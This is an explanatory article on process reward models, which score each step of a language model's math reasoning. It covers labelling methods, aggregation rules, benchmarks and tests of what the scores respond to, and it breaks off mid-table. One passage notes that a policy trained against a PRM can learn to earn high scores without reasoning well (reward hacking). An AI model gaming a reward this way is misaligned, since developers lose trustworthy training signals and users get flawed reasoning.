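# Process reward models for reasoning: interpretability and generalisation

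## What a process reward model is and how it is used

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that reads another model's written reasoning in order and gives each step a score or verdict. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do better on mathematics and other multi-step tasks when they write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole solution a single score for whether the final answer is right. Developers use both kinds of model to choose among several solutions to the same problem and to train the model that writes the solutions, called the policy. A PRM can also steer an unfinished solution.

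Most of the research is on mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and a person with the right training can usually tell whether a line follows from those before it.

### One wrong step, two kinds of score

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate step labels with a short algebra problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Suppose a policy writes the following solution:

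1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. Expanding the bracket gives 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

Step 4 multiplies the 3x by 2 but not the 7. The right-hand side should read 6x − 14, which leads to x = 14.

An ORM might return 0.15 for this solution, meaning that 7 is probably not the answer. It could give the same score to a solution that went wrong in its first line. A PRM might return 0.98, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.60, and the drop at step 4 shows where the error is. The final 0.60 reflects an ambiguity in how to judge step 5, since x = 7 follows from step 4 but step 4 is false.

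A PRM takes a problem p and the solution up to and including step t, and returns a score for that step, rₜ = PRM(p, s₁, …, sₜ), usually between 0 and 1. An ORM takes the problem and the full solution and returns one number. Many ORMs also output an estimate after every token (a word or fragment of a word), which can make them look like PRMs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes the two by what they learn to predict. Every estimate from an ORM has the same target, the correctness of the final answer, while a PRM has a separate target for each step.

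Training compares each step score r with a label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, usually using the cross-entropy loss, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. For step 4, whose label is 0, a score of 0.10 gives a loss of about 0.11, while a score of 0.95 would give about 3.0. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all labelled steps.

### The first step labels

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two approaches. It used grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a false statement or a move that must be undone to reach the correct solution. Earlier steps counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect, so step 5 of the fraction example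 would get the label 0. The training set had only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

The ORM and the PRM performed about equally well. When each reward model chose among 96 sampled solutions per problem, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step, was 4.4% for the ORM and 3.5% for the PRM, but the ranges (0.6 to 8.3% and 0.5 to 6.5%, depending on whether both raters had to agree) are too wide for the gap to mean much. Surprisingly, the ORM's predictions agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

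Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a stronger base model, GPT-4, and harder problems, from the MATH dataset of competition problems. They collected and released PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labels were positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were correct but made no progress, and the researchers could later count them as either positive or negative. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so step 5 of the example would get no label. The researchers favoured showing labellers solutions that the current PRM scored highly but that reached a wrong answer, because each was known to contain a mistake the PRM had missed.

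This time the PRM beat both the ORM and a simple vote among the solutions at every sample size, and the gap grew with the number of samples. The two large models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second, smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large PRM to label them instead of humans. Process supervision won there too. They attributed the difference from the DeepMind result to scale, arguing that a small amount of process supervision works about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that a large amount works better. Human labels at that scale are expensive, and many later PRMs learn instead from rollouts, which are completions sampled from a given step to see how often they reach the right answer.

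### Combining step scores

To compare whole solutions, a PRM's user must combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose the policy tries the fraction problem a second time and reaches 14 in five correct but clumsy steps, each of which the PRM scores 0.70. Four common rules score the two attempts as follows.

| Rule | Flawed solution (answer 7) | Correct solution (answer 14) |
|---|---|---|
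| Minimum of the step scores | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Last step score | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mean of the step scores | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Product of the step scores | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The mean ranks the wrong solution higher, because four good scores dilute one bad one. The last score ranks this pair correctly by a small margin, and it would fail if the PRM had given step 5 a 0.75 for following correctly from step 4. The minimum and the product both respond to the slip, but the product also falls as the number of steps grows. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and ten give 0.60.

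Lightman and colleagues used the product, which they read as the probability that every step is correct. The choice hardly mattered in their tests, where selecting solutions by the product solved 78.2% of problems and selecting by the minimum solved 77.6%. It matters more when the step scores mean something else. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, points out that a PRM with rollout labels estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Multiplying these estimates makes no sense, because they depend on one another and the last one already accounts for the whole solution. In that team's experiments, the last score did best for PRMs with rollout labels, while the product and minimum did better for PRMs with labels from humans or a language model. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had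 found the same pattern for the last score.

Researchers have not settled on one aggregation rule. The experiments in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) use the product of the step scores for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, and the minimum for PRMs that output other real-valued scores. Comparing two PRMs therefore partly compares their aggregation rules, unless researchers use the same rule for both or give each model the rule that suits its labels.

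### Three uses

The simplest use is best-of-N. The policy writes N solutions, the PRM scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest combined score. Lightman and colleagues used N up to 1,860 to reach their 78.2%, on 500 problems held back from training. Weighted majority voting instead adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. If three samples make the slip and answer 7 with a minimum score of 0.10 each, and one sample answers 14 with 0.70, a plain vote returns 7, but the weighted vote returns 14 because its total is 0.70, against 0.30 for 7.

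Guided search uses the PRM's scores while the policy is still writing the solution. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version, beam search. The policy proposes N candidates for the first step, and the search keeps the N/M with the highest PRM scores. The policy then writes M continuations of each, restoring the count to N, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. In the fraction problem, some candidates for step 4 would read 6x − 7 and others 6x − 14, and the search would drop the 6x − 7 candidates before the policy used any more computation on them.

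The PRM's mistakes also do more harm during search. If it judges a right step wrong (a false rejection), search can permanently discard a sound line of reasoning, and if it judges a wrong step right (a false acceptance), the remaining computation goes into extending a flawed solution. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that choosing after every step gave 1–2% more wrong final answers than choosing at the end.

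The third use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores the policy's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the only reward is for the final answer, the flawed solution gets no reward, and training discourages steps 1 to 3 as much as step 4. A reward for each step can penalise the step that contains the mistake. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), one early system, Math-Shepherd, fed its step scores directly into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Uesato and colleagues used PRM scores less directly. They built solutions by sampling 96 candidates for each step and continuing from the one with the highest score, then trained the policy to imitate those solutions. This lowered the rate of wrong final answers from 14.1% to 12.9% but barely changed trace error.

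Errors in a PRM are a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than in the other two uses, because the policy changes in response to the PRM's output and can learn to get high scores without reasoning well. Researchers call this reward hacking.

### Step scorers and step judges

PRMs come in two main designs. A step scorer, or discriminative PRM, outputs only a number or a label. Developers typically take a language model, replace the final layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a score, and train the result on labelled steps. Others keep the original layer and train the model to produce a single symbol after each step, such as + or −. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also classifies these symbol-producing models as discriminative, because they give a judgement without justifying it. Step scorers take little compute to run because a single pass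 over the solution scores every step.

A step judge, or generative PRM, writes an analysis of the step, called a rationale, before giving its verdict. For step 4 of the example, the rationale might be that the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket and 2 × 7 is 14, so the line should read 5x = 6x − 14. The verdict would then be "wrong". According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, the usual way to get a numerical score is to compare the strengths that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. If the raw strengths are a for "yes" and b for "no", the score is eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so strengths of 1.0 and 3.2 give 0.10. A step judge has to generate text for each step, which a scorer does not, but its advocates expect it to give better verdicts and be more transparent.

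### How researchers test step evaluators

Best-of-N results used to be the usual evidence that a PRM worked, but they depend heavily on the policy that generates the solutions and are weak evidence of whether the PRM found the errors. Two benchmarks test error-finding directly.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve language models to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. The task is to identify the earliest wrong step or to say that every step is correct. Errors include miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. In the fraction example, the right answer is step 4. The benchmark ignores later steps because a valid deduction from a false premise, such as step 5, has no clear label.

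The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult reference solutions. Three of them marked each solution, and if they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more until three gave the same response. The researchers discarded the solutions that still had no agreement, about 30%, so the benchmark may lack some of the hardest cases. The labels also show that an ORM's target can miss many wrong steps. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest set.

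The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of two accuracies, where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error and b is the share of flawless solutions that it passes. Accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3 give a score of 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.6. A model that approved every solution would score 0, because a would be 0 even though b would be 1. Published scores use a scale of 0 to 100, and in the original tests they ranged from 5.1 for a small Llama model to 87.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini.

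A PRM that outputs numbers needs a cut-off for this test, and researchers choose it in different ways. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step below 0.5 as the error. Zheng and colleagues picked the cut-off that scored best on the grade-school problems, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* picks the one that scores best on the MATH problems. Tuning the cut-off on part of the test inflates a model's score somewhat, so small differences between papers mean little.

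PRMBench, from Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, covers a wider range of faults with less human labour. It contains 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. The researchers took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite most of them to include a specified kind of error. The label thus comes from the instruction to insert the error, and people checked only a sample: five volunteers reviewed 10% of the cases and approved over 92% of the changes. The nine types of test fall into three groups:

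- Simplicity: redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness: false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a domain where they do not apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity: missing conditions, subtly altered statements that still look right, and several different correct solutions to one problem, all of which the PRM should accept.

The two benchmarks define a bad step differently. A redundant but true step counts as an error in PRMBench but not in ProcessBench. They also score models differently. PRMBench's PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. Song and colleagues chose the weights to widen the differences between models' scores. Human volunteers scored 83.8, and the best models in the original tests scored 68.8.

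Song and colleagues also used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions per problem and found almost no relation between a PRM's success at this task and its PRMScore (a rank correlation of −0.05). Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, 47.0, but the second-best selection result. Seven models with nearly equal selection results are not enough to establish that picking good answers and finding errors are unrelated, but the finding makes it unsafe to infer that a PRM can do the second because it can do the first.

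### Two complaints

Xiong and colleagues criticise most PRMs on two grounds. First, they give a score without a reason. A reader can see from the 0.10 at step 4 where to look, but still has to find the mistake. Second, supervised training on a fixed dataset may limit a PRM to the kinds of reasoning in that dataset. To address both problems, they propose a judge that reasons before giving its verdict. Whether this works depends on two questions that experiments can address. One is whether the written analysis gives the actual grounds for the verdict, or whether the verdict could have been the same with a different analysis. The other is whether a step evaluator stays accurate when the subject, difficulty or style of reasoning changes.

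## Where step labels come from and what they measure

A PRM learns to reproduce its training labels, and a label of 1 can mean either that the step is logically correct or that the policy is likely to reach the right answer after it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* uses "PRM" only for models that judge correctness and calls a model that predicts eventual success a value model. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers use "PRM" for both. A low score at step 4 may therefore mean that the algebra looks wrong or that the policy is unlikely to reach the right answer from there, and a user cannot tell which without knowing where the labels came from.

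### When the two meanings disagree

Step 4 of the flawed fraction solution, 5x = 6x − 7, is false. A policy might continue from it to x = 7, check this by substituting 7 into the fraction, get 7/14 instead of 2/5, expand the bracket again and answer 14. If the policy usually does this, the step has a high value even though it is wrong.

Step 3, 5x = 2(3x − 7), is correct, but its value is low under a weak policy that tends to leave the 7 unmultiplied when expanding the bracket, because that policy will usually fail from there. The same step would have a higher value under a stronger policy.

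*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu et al., 2026) argues against trusting value as a label because it depends on which model continues from the step, and a step's correctness should not. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) argues that absolute correctness is ambiguous as a reward, because a wrong step can help a policy by ruling out an approach. The better label depends largely on the use. Correctness is needed to find the mistake in a solution, while value is needed to choose which partial solution a search program should extend.

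### Labels from people

Human annotation is the most direct record of correctness, though it can also reflect whether a step seemed promising. PRM800K's labellers gave a positive label only to steps that were both correct and reasonable, and a negative label could mean that a step was unreasonable rather than incorrect.

People also find it hard to label steps. Among the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept for ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on 95.9% of the error-free grade-school solutions but only 47.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with errors. Before they had reference solutions, the annotators hesitated whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem.

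Lightman and colleagues estimated that labelling mainly convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions. For this estimate, they again used their large PRM in place of human labellers.

A program can replace the annotator when the reasoning is formal enough. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) rewrites each step of a logic problem as a self-contained inference and checks it with Z3, an automated theorem prover. The resulting labels measure only correctness, but the method is limited to steps that a program can translate into logic.

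### Labels from rollouts

Rollout labels need only the problem's final answer. The procedure takes the solution up to step i, has the policy complete it M times, and counts how many completions end in the right answer. The estimated step value is

Q̂ᵢ = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_M) / M,

where rⱼ is 1 if completion j reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A soft label is this fraction itself. A hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeds and 0 if none does.

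The method replaces human labour with a lot of computation. A solution with ten steps needs 80 completions if each step gets eight. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, estimate that this approach takes 38.8 times as much compute as training an ORM. Xiong and colleagues used 16 completions per step for their judge, StepWiser, and labelling the solutions of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

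Even so, the estimates are rough. With eight completions and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) proposes training on the count, K successes out of N, because training on the ratio treats a noisy estimate as the true value.

Sampling more completions improves the value estimate, but it also makes a step that rarely leads to success more likely to get a positive hard label. If the policy succeeds from a step once in 20 attempts on average, the step has a 34% chance of a positive label with eight completions and a 56% chance with 16. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies PRMs for problems that combine text and images, derives a similar result, that positive labels based on few successes are the least reliable.

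*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* tested stricter cut-offs on 3 million training examples. Raising the required share of successes from 1/8 towards 7/8 made the PRM steadily worse at both selecting solutions and finding errors. A likely reason is that the policy usually fails on hard problems even after correct steps, so a strict cut-off labels many correct steps as wrong.

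### Three rules for turning values into labels

The hard label doesn't depend on how the value changes along the solution. A step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% gets the same hard label as one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. Xiong and colleagues compared hard labels with two rules that take the change into account.

- **Absolute value:** accept the step if Q̂ᵢ > 0.
- **Value ratio:** accept the step if Q̂ᵢ / Q̂ᵢ₋₁ > γ, where γ is a chosen threshold.
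- **Value plus advantage:** accept the step if Q̂ᵢ + αAᵢ > 0, where α is a chosen weight. The advantage Aᵢ is the change from the previous step in the chance that at least one of n completions succeeds. That chance is 1 − (1 − Q̂)ⁿ.

Suppose a solution has four steps, with 16 rollouts from each, and the numbers that succeed are 12, 10, 2 and 2, in step order. The table uses γ = 0.8, α = 0.4 and n = 4, the settings Xiong and colleagues chose for their smaller model.

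| Step | Successes | Value | Absolute value | Value ratio | Value plus advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 16 | 0.750 | accept | accept | accept |
| 2 | 10 of 16 | 0.625 | accept | 0.83, accept | 0.62, accept |
| 3 | 2 of 16 | 0.125 | accept | 0.20, reject | −0.10, reject |
| 4 | 2 of 16 | 0.125 | accept | 1.00, accept | 0.13, accept |

The absolute rule accepts every step, because two completions still succeeded after step 3. The ratio rule rejects only step 3, where the value falls to a fifth of what it was. The value-plus-advantage rule also rejects step 3. The chance that at least one of four completions succeeds drops there from 0.98 to 0.41, an advantage of −0.57, so the step's score is 0.125 − 0.4 × 0.57, or about −0.10. Both relative rules accept step 4, because the solution was already in a bad position after step 3.

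Step 1 has no earlier step to compare with. It passes the ratio rule if the policy, starting from the bare problem, succeeds less than 15/16 of the time. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which applies a ratio rule to writing software tests, instead accepts a first step if its value is at least 0.5. It uses the same threshold when the previous value is zero, which makes the ratio undefined.

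A threshold below 1 leaves only a little room for sampling error. With nine successes at step 2 instead of ten, the ratio would be 0.75 and the rule would reject the step. A harmless step that kept the true value at 0.75 would still get nine or fewer successes about 8% of the time. The tolerance also has a drawback, because the ratio rule at 0.8 accepts the fall from 60% to 55%, as the absolute rule does.

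Xiong and colleagues conclude that the relative rules consistently give better judges. Their ProcessBench results support this for the 7-billion-parameter judge, which scored 53.8 with absolute labels, 60.5 with ratio labels and 61.9 with value plus advantage, but not for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which scored 36.1, 36.2 and 34.8 respectively. Among step scorers, the ratio rule did worst at both sizes.

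### Wrong steps that succeed and right steps that fail

Sampling more rollouts does not eliminate two errors in labels meant to measure whether a step is correct. A wrong step gets a good label when the policy later repairs the mistake, and a correct step gets a bad label when the policy is too weak to finish the problem. A stronger policy makes the second error less common but the first more common, because it also repairs more mistakes.

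Xie and colleagues measured the combined effect by comparing hard rollout labels from seven policies, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, against the human labels in the PRM800K test set. The labels agreed on only 61.0 to 66.5% of steps. The largest policy's labels matched the human labels less often (63.1%) than those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics (65.5%).

The size of the problem varies with the task. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* reports a manual review of 450 step labels that changed 46 of them, or about 10%. The reviewers were correcting existing labels, though, and people may accept a doubtful label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

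Rollouts from a wrong step can still reach the right answer, so Xie and colleagues add a check before counting them. A language model searches each rollout that reaches the right answer for a later passage that explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If it finds one, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. Suppose two of eight rollouts from the false step 4 reach 14, and both do so by explicitly correcting the error and redoing the bracket. The ordinary hard label for step 4 would be 1, but the check changes it to 0.

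With a 7-billion-parameter model as the checker, this raised the F1 score of the labels by 3.3 to 16.4 points, depending on the policy. For the policy that produced the training data, F1 rose from 0.671 to 0.729, and agreement with the human labels rose only from 66.5% to 69.3%. A PRM trained on the corrected labels still scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, against 30.4 for one trained on the raw labels. The check can miss cases where the policy recovers from an error without comment, for example by writing 6x − 14 in the next line. It also doesn't directly help with correct steps that fail, since it only changes successes into failures.

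Xie and colleagues used the PRM to revise its own training labels. After a first round of training, the PRM scored every step. Where its score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score, then trained the PRM again. For example, a step with label 0 and score 0.9 would get the new label 0.9. They lowered the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1 over three rounds, and the PRM's ProcessBench score rose to 57.4.

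The danger is that the PRM reinforces its own mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that little noise is left after the first correction, so when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the prediction. This is hard to accept as stated, because they also found that about 30% of the corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones. The benchmark gain is better evidence that the revision works than this argument is.

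In one of their two worked cases, the PRM trained on raw labels gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step asserting that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37), while the PRM trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6. In the other, the raw-label PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23, while the corrected-label PRM gave it 90.6. The low score in the second case may have had some basis, because the printed line writes the last term of the sum as 1 and then adds 2.

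### Rollouts, a strong model and people compared

A strong language model can also read a solution and label each step directly. Like human labels, these labels are meant to measure correctness, and their accuracy is limited by the model's ability to check the mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* compares all three sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from each, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the strong model and PRM800K as the source of human labels. The last column gives the average percentage of problems solved when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

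| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Strong model (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it was trained on the fewest solutions. On best-of-8, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels scored highest of the four, but simple majority voting beat them all with 66.2. Only the PRMs in the two middle rows were trained on the same solutions, so part of the advantage of human labels could come from PRM800K's choice of problems and solutions.

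The results by difficulty fit the distinction between correctness and value. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels scored 74.0 and the one trained on human labels scored 68.2. The policy nearly always solves such problems, so a failed rollout is good evidence of a mistake. On Omni-MATH, the rollout-trained PRM scored 19.8 and the human-trained one scored 44.3, even though the human labels covered only problems from the MATH dataset. The rollout-trained PRM accepted only 54.4% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3% for the human-trained one. We would expect this gap if the rollout-trained PRM had learned to treat difficulty as error.

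A sharper test uses solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. Averaged over the four problem sources, the base model located the error in 3.8% of these solutions when trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels and in 38.2% when trained on human labels. Several published PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, so these PRMs were working much like ORMs.

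The Qwen team's remedy, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the strong model agree on where the first error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter, and a PRM trained on them found errors about as well as one trained on all the strong model's labels. The filter in effect selects solutions for which correctness and value identify the same first error. The difference between hard and soft labels was small before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team explains this by saying that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes the distinction between right and wrong less clear.

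The team filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million for the PRMs it released. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the best overall in its own ProcessBench comparison.

Labels from a strong model are less reliable when the criterion is vague. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a PRM for systems that search documents before answering, using step labels from QwQ-32B. The researchers labelled 50 runs themselves and agreed with 84% of the model's step labels. They also compared the labels with a frontier model's, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that give an answer but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning steps, where the labeller had to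 decide whether a passage added useful new information.

### Step rewards from outcome labels

Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels altogether. Their method, the implicit PRM, starts with two copies of a language model and trains one of them while the other stays fixed as a reference. It defines the score of a complete solution y as

r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained and reference models assign to the solution, and β is a scaling constant, set to 0.05 in the experiments. Training needs only the final answers: it raises r for solutions that get the answer right and lowers it for the others, as for any ORM.

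The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A step's reward is the sum of the terms for its tokens. If the trained model gives step 4 a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.08, the reward is 0.05 × log(0.02/0.08), or about −0.07.

Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total of step rewards up to step t equals β log E[exp(r(y)/β)], where E is the average over completions that the reference model would write from that point. This total is a form of step value that lies between the plain average of the final scores, which soft labels estimate, and their maximum, which corresponds to hard labels. A single step's reward is the change in this value, or the step's advantage.

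The proof shows only that the running total predicts the ORM's own final score. The identity follows from the algebra of probabilities and holds for any two language models, trained or not. Whether the ORM's score tracks real success depends on how well the outcome training went.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, implicit PRMs selected solutions to MATH problems better than a PRM built with Math-Shepherd's method, and further training on step labels did not improve them. But when the Qwen team tested two implicit PRMs from Cui and colleagues' project on finding errors, they scored only 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, and both rejected more than half of the error-free grade-school solutions. The method appeals to Cui and colleagues because outcome labels are easy enough to obtain that the PRM can be updated throughout the policy's training.

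Other methods get step labels from outcomes more crudely. According to the survey by Zheng and colleagues, FreePRM assigns steps provisional labels, or pseudo-labels, based on whether the final answer is correct.

### Labels without answers

The method of Gadetsky and colleagues does without the final answers too. It inserts a + after each step up to a supposed first error and a − after the error, then reads off how probable a language model finds those marks. Suppose the model gives + a probability of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 after the first three steps of the flawed fraction solution, 0.30 after step 4 and 0.50 after step 5. The hypothesis that step 4 is the first error scores 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 0.54. The hypothesis that there is no error scores 0.12. (The method uses the logarithms of these products.)

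The model scored several marked solutions in one prompt, so that earlier ones served as examples for later ones. The combined score could become very high when every solution was marked as having its error at the same position, regardless of where the errors actually were, so the researchers added a correction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM to choose error positions that score well.

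The result is still a judgement of correctness, made by the model that supplies the probabilities. A PRM trained using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the solutions in PRM800K, without their labels, scored 58.3 on ProcessBench's grade-school problems and 39.8 on Omni-MATH. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct itself got 49.8 and 26.6 when scoring each solution separately. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that their PRM may trail the best supervised ones at locating errors, but describe it as competitive in best-of-8 selection. That comparison has little power to separate PRMs, since all ten, including theirs, averaged between 60.0 and 60.8%.

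### Where one step ends and the next begins

Every step label also depends on how the text is split into steps. Most researchers split at blank lines, which suits some writing styles better than others. Xiong and colleagues show a solution in which "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" is one step and the equation it introduces is the next. The introductory line can hardly be wrong, so its label gives a PRM almost no information.

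Zheng and colleagues had the same problem when they built ProcessBench. They removed the line breaks from every solution and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones at logical boundaries. The model changed the wording in under 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer had changed.

Xiong and colleagues instead taught the policy to mark its own steps as it writes. They had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divide correct solutions into chunks using three rules. Each chunk should serve one purpose, its reasoning should be continuous, and a new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase, such as checking the result after solving an equation. They kept only divisions that reproduced the original text exactly and fine-tuned the policy on them.

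The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average solution fell from 9.6 steps to 6.0, while its accuracy on 500 MATH problems stayed about the same (44.2% before and 44.7% after). The 7-billion-parameter policy's average solution fell from 9.9 steps to 6.8, with accuracy unchanged at 73.3%. These shorter solutions reduced the number of steps to label from about 5.5 million to 3.5 million, which saves about 32 million completions at 16 rollouts per step.

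The new division also improved the judges that Xiong and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. With ratio labels, the judges' ProcessBench score rose from 31.0 to 36.2. The division made almost no difference to step scorers. Xiong and colleagues expected it to help most with thinking models, which write long reasoning with checks and corrections before they answer. Cutting at blank lines splits that reasoning into more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. Xiong and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test their method on such long reasoning.

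## What a single step score responds to

Researchers who disagree about whether PRMs are interpretable often mean different things by the word. Some mean that the score shows where a solution went wrong. The survey by Zheng and colleagues rates PRMs above ORMs for this reason. Lightman and colleagues likewise argued that step-level feedback is easier for people to interpret because it gives the exact location of a mistake. They also expected this feedback to make the policy's reasoning easier to follow, which could happen even if the PRM's scores stayed opaque.

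Others mean that the score shows why a step is wrong. Xiong and colleagues object that PRMs give a score without a reason, and Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. They instead have a language model check each solution against a list of criteria written for that problem and record which step each criterion applies to. A step then loses credit for a stated reason, such as an arithmetic error.

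A PRM can also identify a faulty step for a bad reason. It may have scored step 4 of the flawed fraction solution at 0.10 because it in some way checked the multiplication. Or it may have done so because steps with similar wording were often labelled wrong in the training data, in which case a correct expansion with the same wording would also get a low score. Without examining the network's internal activations, researchers can investigate this by changing the PRM's input and seeing whether the score changes.

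### Scoring a solution without its question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran this kind of test on four reward models. The three PRMs were the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from the RLHFlow project. The fourth model was an 8-billion-parameter ORM, also from RLHFlow. They used a PRM's score for the last step as its score for the whole solution, so their results reveal little about the scores of earlier steps.

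They made six kinds of edit:

- removing the question
- removing the first half of the steps
- removing the last half of the steps
- removing every step and leaving only the final answer
- replacing the question with one from another problem
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones, while leaving the solution as it was.

For the smaller Skywork PRM, the researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question in four mathematics datasets and plotted how much each edit changed the score. Removing the question generally changed it least. Substituting another question changed it more, and altering the numbers changed it even more, especially on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Of the four deletions, removing every step had the largest effect. The ranking of solutions to the same problem was also most stable when only the question was missing.

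Xu and colleagues then used the edited inputs for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved across four datasets. The Skywork PRM chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the Llama reward models chose among eight solutions from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| What the reward model read | Skywork PRM (1.5B) | Llama PRM | Llama ORM |
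|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one solution, no selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of steps missing | 65.5 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Last half of steps missing | 64.6 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Another problem's question | 65.4 | 23.2 | 24.0 |

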